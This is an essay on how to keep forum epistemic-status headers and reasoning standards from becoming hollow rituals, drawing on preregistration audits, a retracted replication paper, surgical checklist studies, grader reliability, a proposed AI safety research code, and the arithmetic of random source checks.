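Preregistration means putting a dated plan for a study in a public archive before seeing the data. A psychologist who measures ten outcomes and reports only the one that looks good will mislead readers. If a plan named the main outcome, readers can notice the switch. The journal *Psychological Science* began awarding a badge to articles with such a plan. To earn it, authors stated on a form where the plan was. They could also list any departures from the plan, but the journal did not review the plans.

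Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, reviewed every article that earned the badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans they found, either because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as a sample size. Two raters then compared the other 27 studies with their plans on six points, including the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical analysis.

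| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| No deviations from the plan | 2 |
| Deviations, all disclosed | 1 |
| Deviations, only some fully disclosed | 15 |
| Deviations, none fully disclosed | 9 |

The badge was good evidence that a plan existed, but poor evidence that the authors had followed it or told readers where they had not.

Many of the deviations were probably harmless. Some authors made changes that reviewers requested, and others did not mention removing duplicate IP addresses because they considered it standard practice. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and disclosed the error. Claesen and colleagues did not judge how much each deviation mattered, and they stress that an undisclosed deviation is not evidence of manipulation.

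They also recorded no deviation when a plan was vague enough to fit several analyses. An audit of forum headers would have the same problem with "fairly confident", so authors who expect an audit have a reason to be vague.

These were some of the first preregistered studies in psychology, and authors may have improved since. A later analysis, reported in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, found that 15 of 92 published studies (16%) had fully followed their plans, compared with 7% in the earlier sample, but the two counts may have used different rules.

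Preregistration may also change less than its advocates hope. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Researchers who preregistered more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed. But their studies did not have fewer statistical errors or a smaller share of positive results. One would expect a smaller share if preregistration had stopped researchers from hiding failures.

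### A retraction over preregistration

In 2023 a paper by Protzko and colleagues seemed to show the benefits of careful practice. Four laboratories had tried to replicate 16 new findings using large samples, preregistration and open methods. They succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. The Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration whose executive director co-wrote the paper, presented it as evidence that the reforms were working.

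Bak-Coleman and Devezer's *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* objected that the project was originally meant to test something else, whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink in later studies. They also said that the project's researchers had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, although the project's paper claimed they had.

Anyone could check this because the project's files were public. The blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) reports two analysis plans, from 2018 and 2019, neither of which appeared to describe the paper's main analysis. The paper's authors had added the files containing that analysis about a year after the second plan. A week after the critics emailed them, they still could not say whether the analysis matched a preregistration.

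The journal retracted the paper on September 24, 2024. Its notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites the missing preregistration and says that the authors chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The blogger who quotes the notice trusts replication more than preregistration, but points out that preregistration had revealed the change of purpose. If somebody reads it, a filed plan can expose hollow compliance even when it doesn't prevent it.

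In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, describes how much work that took. The journal's investigation lasted more than seven months. Peer reviewers had asked about missing details, but the paper was still published. Hullman now advises against trusting anyone who says that "a few simple rituals" will produce solid science.

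One commenter on her post said that many published papers have similar faults and retractions take too much work to be a general remedy. Another asked which of the paper's 17 authors would have wanted to tell the other 16 to stop. A popular forum post can similarly go unchecked if each reader assumes that someone else has checked it.

The case shows that experts in a standard can fail to meet it. Critics examined this paper closely because it was about rigor, so the case can't be used to estimate how often such claims are false.

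### Checklists in the operating room

Researchers who study surgery can measure whether a standard saves lives as well as whether people follow it. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item checklist designed to improve team communication and make care more consistent. The test took place at eight hospitals in cities as different as Toronto, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania.

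Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. They compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
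| Patients who died | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data were compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving reported in the first study.

One explanation is that many teams complied only on paper. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation, but the surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that many teams had probably not really used it. Someone can tick all the boxes while the rest of the team gets on with other things. Leape also thought three months was too short for teams to learn to work differently.

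The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so part of the drop could be due to other improvements, or to staff taking more care because researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and the fall in deaths was not statistically significant in the first study's four hospitals in richer countries either.

These explanations call for different responses. If teams ticked the boxes without stopping to talk, hospitals should train them and observe what they do. If the checklist has little effect even when teams use it properly, stricter enforcement would waste time. Before policing epistemic status headers, a forum should likewise find out whether an honest header helps readers judge an argument.

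### Whether graders agree

Anyone who enforces a standard of reasoning has to recognize when an author has met it. After the September 11 attacks in 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons a year later, the US government wrote down standards for intelligence analysis. Among other things, analysts must express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. Sabien's guidelines for LessWrong include much the same requirements.

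*Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) tested whether people could apply these standards consistently. Fifteen raters used a rubric based on them to grade 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. Individual raters' scores were unreliable, even though the raters had been trained and had practiced together. Averages across several raters were much more reliable, and the paper recommends at least three raters per report.

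Averaging several raters' scores increases reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. If a single rater's scores had a hypothetical reliability of 0.4 and raters made independent errors, a standard formula gives a reliability of 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67 for the average of three raters and 0.87 for the average of ten.

A single moderator would be a poor judge of whether an author had "considered alternatives" or stated a sincere crux. Three moderators would do better but use three times as much moderator time. Even if they agreed, that wouldn't prove their scores measured sound reasoning, since raters who like the same polished style would also agree. Forums can avoid much of this problem by checking narrower claims, such as whether a source supports the sentence that cites it.

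### A code for AI safety research

Navaie's code for AI safety research, proposed in July 2026, sets out eight principles and tries to prevent hollow compliance with them. Its requirements increase with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label conjectures, list their main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, but anyone whose claim would justify releasing an AI system must normally meet all eight principles.

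To see what researchers already do, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment.

| Practice | Papers (of 10) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Meets the test for transparency | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Meets the test for complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 | 0–27.8% |

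Signaling theory predicts this pattern. Authors can write about limitations alone in an afternoon, but independent verification requires another team to spend time and risk embarrassing the authors. Admitting limitations is also the closest match to an epistemic status header. If forum posts resemble these papers, headers will be much more common than outside checks of the posts' arguments.

The evidence is thin, however. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have given the same answers. The confidence intervals account for the small sample but not for coding mistakes. Navaie calls the results indicative, describes the limitations test as a deliberately low bar, and plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. All ten were research papers, and forum posts may be better or worse.

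In a separate exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. None earned any points for a structured account of its uncertainties. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every research area, but Navaie's own table shows averages of 0.75 to 1 in three of the four areas. The rubric awards 1 point for strong internal checks, so a paper can score on independent verification even if no outsider has tested its claim.

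The code includes seven mechanisms to discourage people from gaming it. A forum could adapt each of them.

| Mechanism | What it is meant to prevent | Possible forum version |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of accepted papers | Promising data or code that does not exist | Checking the sources of random posts |
| A lottery for independent tests of important claims | Choosing which claims face a test | Drawing posts by lot for close review |
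| Digital fingerprints of released files | Changing files without telling anyone | A public history of edits |
| A public record of errors and replies | Ignoring known mistakes | Corrections at the top of the post |
| A public log of withheld material | Using danger as an excuse for secrecy | A note saying what the author cannot share, and why |
| Required details in reports of attacks on a system | Reporting a test without saying what it tried | Separate header fields for sources and effort |
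| Disclosure of special access | Implying that anyone could repeat the test | Disclosure of private information or personal ties |

Navaie concedes that rich organizations could still produce convincing but empty paperwork. The mechanisms are meant to make this more expensive, but nobody has yet tested whether the full set does. To help researchers with little money, Navaie recommends paying for replications and giving outside checkers free computing time. Another proposal is for funders to set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.

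### What a spot check has to threaten

Random checks can deter hollow compliance even if moderators examine few posts. For an author who weighs only the time involved, doing the form without the work pays when

hours saved > chance of a check × loss if caught.

Suppose checking every source in a post takes five hours, and moderators examine one post in twenty. An author who falsely writes "I checked every source" saves five hours. For the false claim to lose the author time on average, rebuilding their reputation after being caught must take more than 5 / 0.05 = 100 hours.

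The loss must be larger if checks can miss the problem. If a post cites 20 sources and misdescribes four of them, a checker who reads three at random has a 51% chance of finding at least one of the four, so the loss would have to be almost 200 hours. Reading five raises that chance to 72% and lowers the required loss to about 140 hours.

Posting often does not change how large the loss from being caught must be. Someone who fakes the claim in up to twenty posts, and stops if caught, has a 64% chance of being caught if checks never miss a fake. But they also save 64 hours on average, so the loss still has to exceed 100 hours to outweigh the savings.

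Pseudonymous authors can have valuable reputations to lose. Gwern has written under one name for many years, and readers would trust the next essay less if they learned that Gwern had claimed to do checks for an earlier one that were never done. Someone with a new account can abandon it and open another. How often an author's work needs to be checked therefore depends on how valuable the author's name is.

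| Loss if caught | Share of posts moderators must check to deter saving five hours |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | More than 0.5% |
| 100 hours | More than 5% |
| 10 hours | More than 50% |
| 5 hours or less | No rate is high enough |

If a forum checked everyone equally, the checks would mainly deter established members. The forum could check new accounts more often, but honest newcomers would then face delays and questions that regulars avoid.

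Rewarding authors who pass a check would be kinder to newcomers. Suppose a newcomer who fails loses only ten hours' worth of reputation, but one who passes gains 90 hours' worth from a public note that a moderator checked the sources. The difference between passing and failing is then 100 hours, so a one-in-twenty chance of a check gives the newcomer as much reason to do the work as it gives a regular with 100 hours to lose. Newcomers could also request a check, and since it would then be certain, a much smaller reward would be enough.

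Checkers sometimes make mistakes, so under harsh penalties an author with a reputation to protect might retreat to a vague "fairly confident" to avoid a false accusation. It is safer to penalize only clear falsehoods and to take little credit away from authors who admit that they checked nothing. Penalties also don't deter people who add headers out of habit and have never thought about getting caught. Asking them in a comment how they arrived at their 70% might help more than a threat.

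### Headers with checkable facts

When Raemon proposed a fixed menu of header labels in 2018, the discussion was mainly about how to describe confidence. A form could also ask how many hours the author spent and which sources they read in full. This would help prevent hollow compliance by replacing some vague statements with checkable ones. In the preregistration study, 7 of the 38 plans followed a template, and all seven were detailed enough for Claesen and colleagues to assess. However, careful authors may have been more likely to choose a template.

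The list of sources is more useful than the number of hours, because nobody can verify how long a stranger worked. Hours also mean different things for different people, since an economist may see in ten minutes what takes a newcomer a week.

A plainly worded question on the submission page, "How sure are you, and why?", could make the header a weaker sign of group membership. In the earlier invented example, insiders were 12 times as likely as outsiders to include a header. If 90% of insiders and 80% of outsiders answered the question, that ratio would fall to about 1.1.

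The form would take a newcomer a few minutes. But it could increase the outsider discount if readers held a blank answer against the author, especially for essays that members copy from other sites, whose authors never saw the question. The site could label those essays "author not asked".

### Forecasts with a record, and bets

Scored forecasts are the best protection against made-up credences about events with a set date, because people who invent their numbers get worse Brier scores. They do little about the other two claims, except that a good record gives readers a reason to trust someone whose style they dislike.

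Building such a record takes time. After ten forecasts, an imitator who is right half the time has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right. After thirty, the imitator has a 5% chance of getting at least twenty right, while a careful author who is right four times in five has a 97% chance. An author whose posts produce one settled forecast a month would need two and a half years to reach thirty.

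A forum that required a forecasting record would shut out newcomers until they had built one. It could accept scores from forecasting sites instead, but an economist or civil servant who knows one subject deeply may never have used such a site. Readers could also come to expect a forecasting record for arguments that contain no forecast, such as a claim that a proposed law is unfair.

A bet gives people an immediate reason to be honest. An author who puts 30% on an event could offer to pay $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if it happens. If the author really believes 10%, they expect the ticket to return only $10, for an average loss of $20. But a wealthy author can treat $20 as the price of looking sincere, while a student may decline a bet they believe in. Some people also object to gambling or are not allowed to bet on matters connected with their work.

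Bets on human extinction are harder still, because anyone who bet on extinction and won couldn't collect. Instead, the person who expects catastrophe can take the money now and promise to repay more later if humanity survives. The terms then depend partly on interest rates and on whether the lender trusts the borrower, so they are a weaker measure of either party's credence.

### Cruxes on file

Writers could record their cruxes before a debate and return to them afterward, much as researchers who preregister a study fix their plan before seeing the data. This would help address hollow compliance because readers could check whether writers changed their minds when they had said they would.

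In the safety-test example, the author might record a credence of 70% that a company should not rely on passed tests, and say it would fall to 20% if researchers showed that systems cannot tell tests from ordinary use. Suppose researchers show this a year later and the author moves only to 65%. The author may have learned something else in the meantime that justifies the higher number, but should say what it was. Readers now know that the recorded crux explained less of the author's view than it seemed to.

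Experience with preregistration suggests that the forum should freeze the record, so that nobody can rewrite a crux after losing the argument, and link to it from the post. It also suggests that authors should be free to depart from the record if they explain why, because sticking to a bad plan would be worse. Someone has to look at the record again, so the forum could send both participants a reminder after six months, with a short form for reporting what changed.

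None of this helps readers identify which authors belong to the community or makes readers fairer to outsiders. Writing down a crux takes minutes, but debating it with an opponent can take many hours, and fewer people are willing to debate newcomers. Readers might also come to regard anyone without a recorded crux as closed-minded. Recording cruxes only for debates that both sides have agreed to would limit that danger.

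### Random source checks

Source checks apply to factual claims in any style, and they would have helped with the Protzko paper. They target hollow compliance most directly, but they might also reduce the outsider discount a little, because a stranger whose sources hold up has evidence of care even without using the right vocabulary.

Checks may be worthwhile even for popular posts. An EA Forum member who read 20 randomly chosen, highly rated posts guessed that about 30% of such posts had significant problems in their reasoning, with a 90% interval from 10% to 50%. This is one reader's judgment, and many of those problems may have had nothing to do with sources. Still, it suggests that votes alone do not filter out weak posts.

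A forum with paid staff could handle the workload. If 400 posts appeared in a month, checking a sample of one in twenty at two hours each would take 40 hours. Publishing the overall results would also show how common unsupported claims are, which the complaints in the 2018 discussion could not.

Checkers would need to be careful with evidence that has no published source. A civil servant who saw companies clean up the day before an inspection may have no document to link to, and a rule that counts only links would favor people who cite other people's papers. Checkers could instead ask where and when this happened and whether anyone else could confirm it. Some witnesses could answer only in private, so checking their posts would take longer.

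### Judging arguments without their markers

Reviewing arguments without their markers is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses the tendency to discount outsiders' arguments. An editor would rewrite a post in plain prose, remove the author's name and keep any relevant facts, such as the sources checked or a stated probability. Reviewers would then judge the argument without seeing an epistemic status header or the community's vocabulary.

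Because individual graders of reasoning are unreliable, each post would need at least three reviewers. If an editor spent an hour rewriting each post and three reviewers each spent an hour reviewing it, 20 posts a month would take 80 hours. A lottery open to all submissions would give a post by an unknown author the same chance of review as one by a famous author. Choosing only popular posts would miss those that readers had already overlooked.

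An editor could introduce errors in the rewriting by repairing a gap in a weak argument or removing a qualification that a strong one needs. Authors should therefore approve the plain version, and editors should not correct the reasoning. A language model could produce a first draft more cheaply, but someone would still have to compare it with the original.

This would place almost no burden on newcomers, since they would not have to learn a new form, wait years for a forecasting record or find a debating partner. They would spend some time approving the rewrite, and readers might still recognize authors who write on an unusual subject.

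The forum could also compare the reviewers' ratings with the points each original post received. If outsiders' posts regularly got fewer points than insiders' posts with equal ratings, readers would be penalizing something other than argument quality, though not necessarily style.
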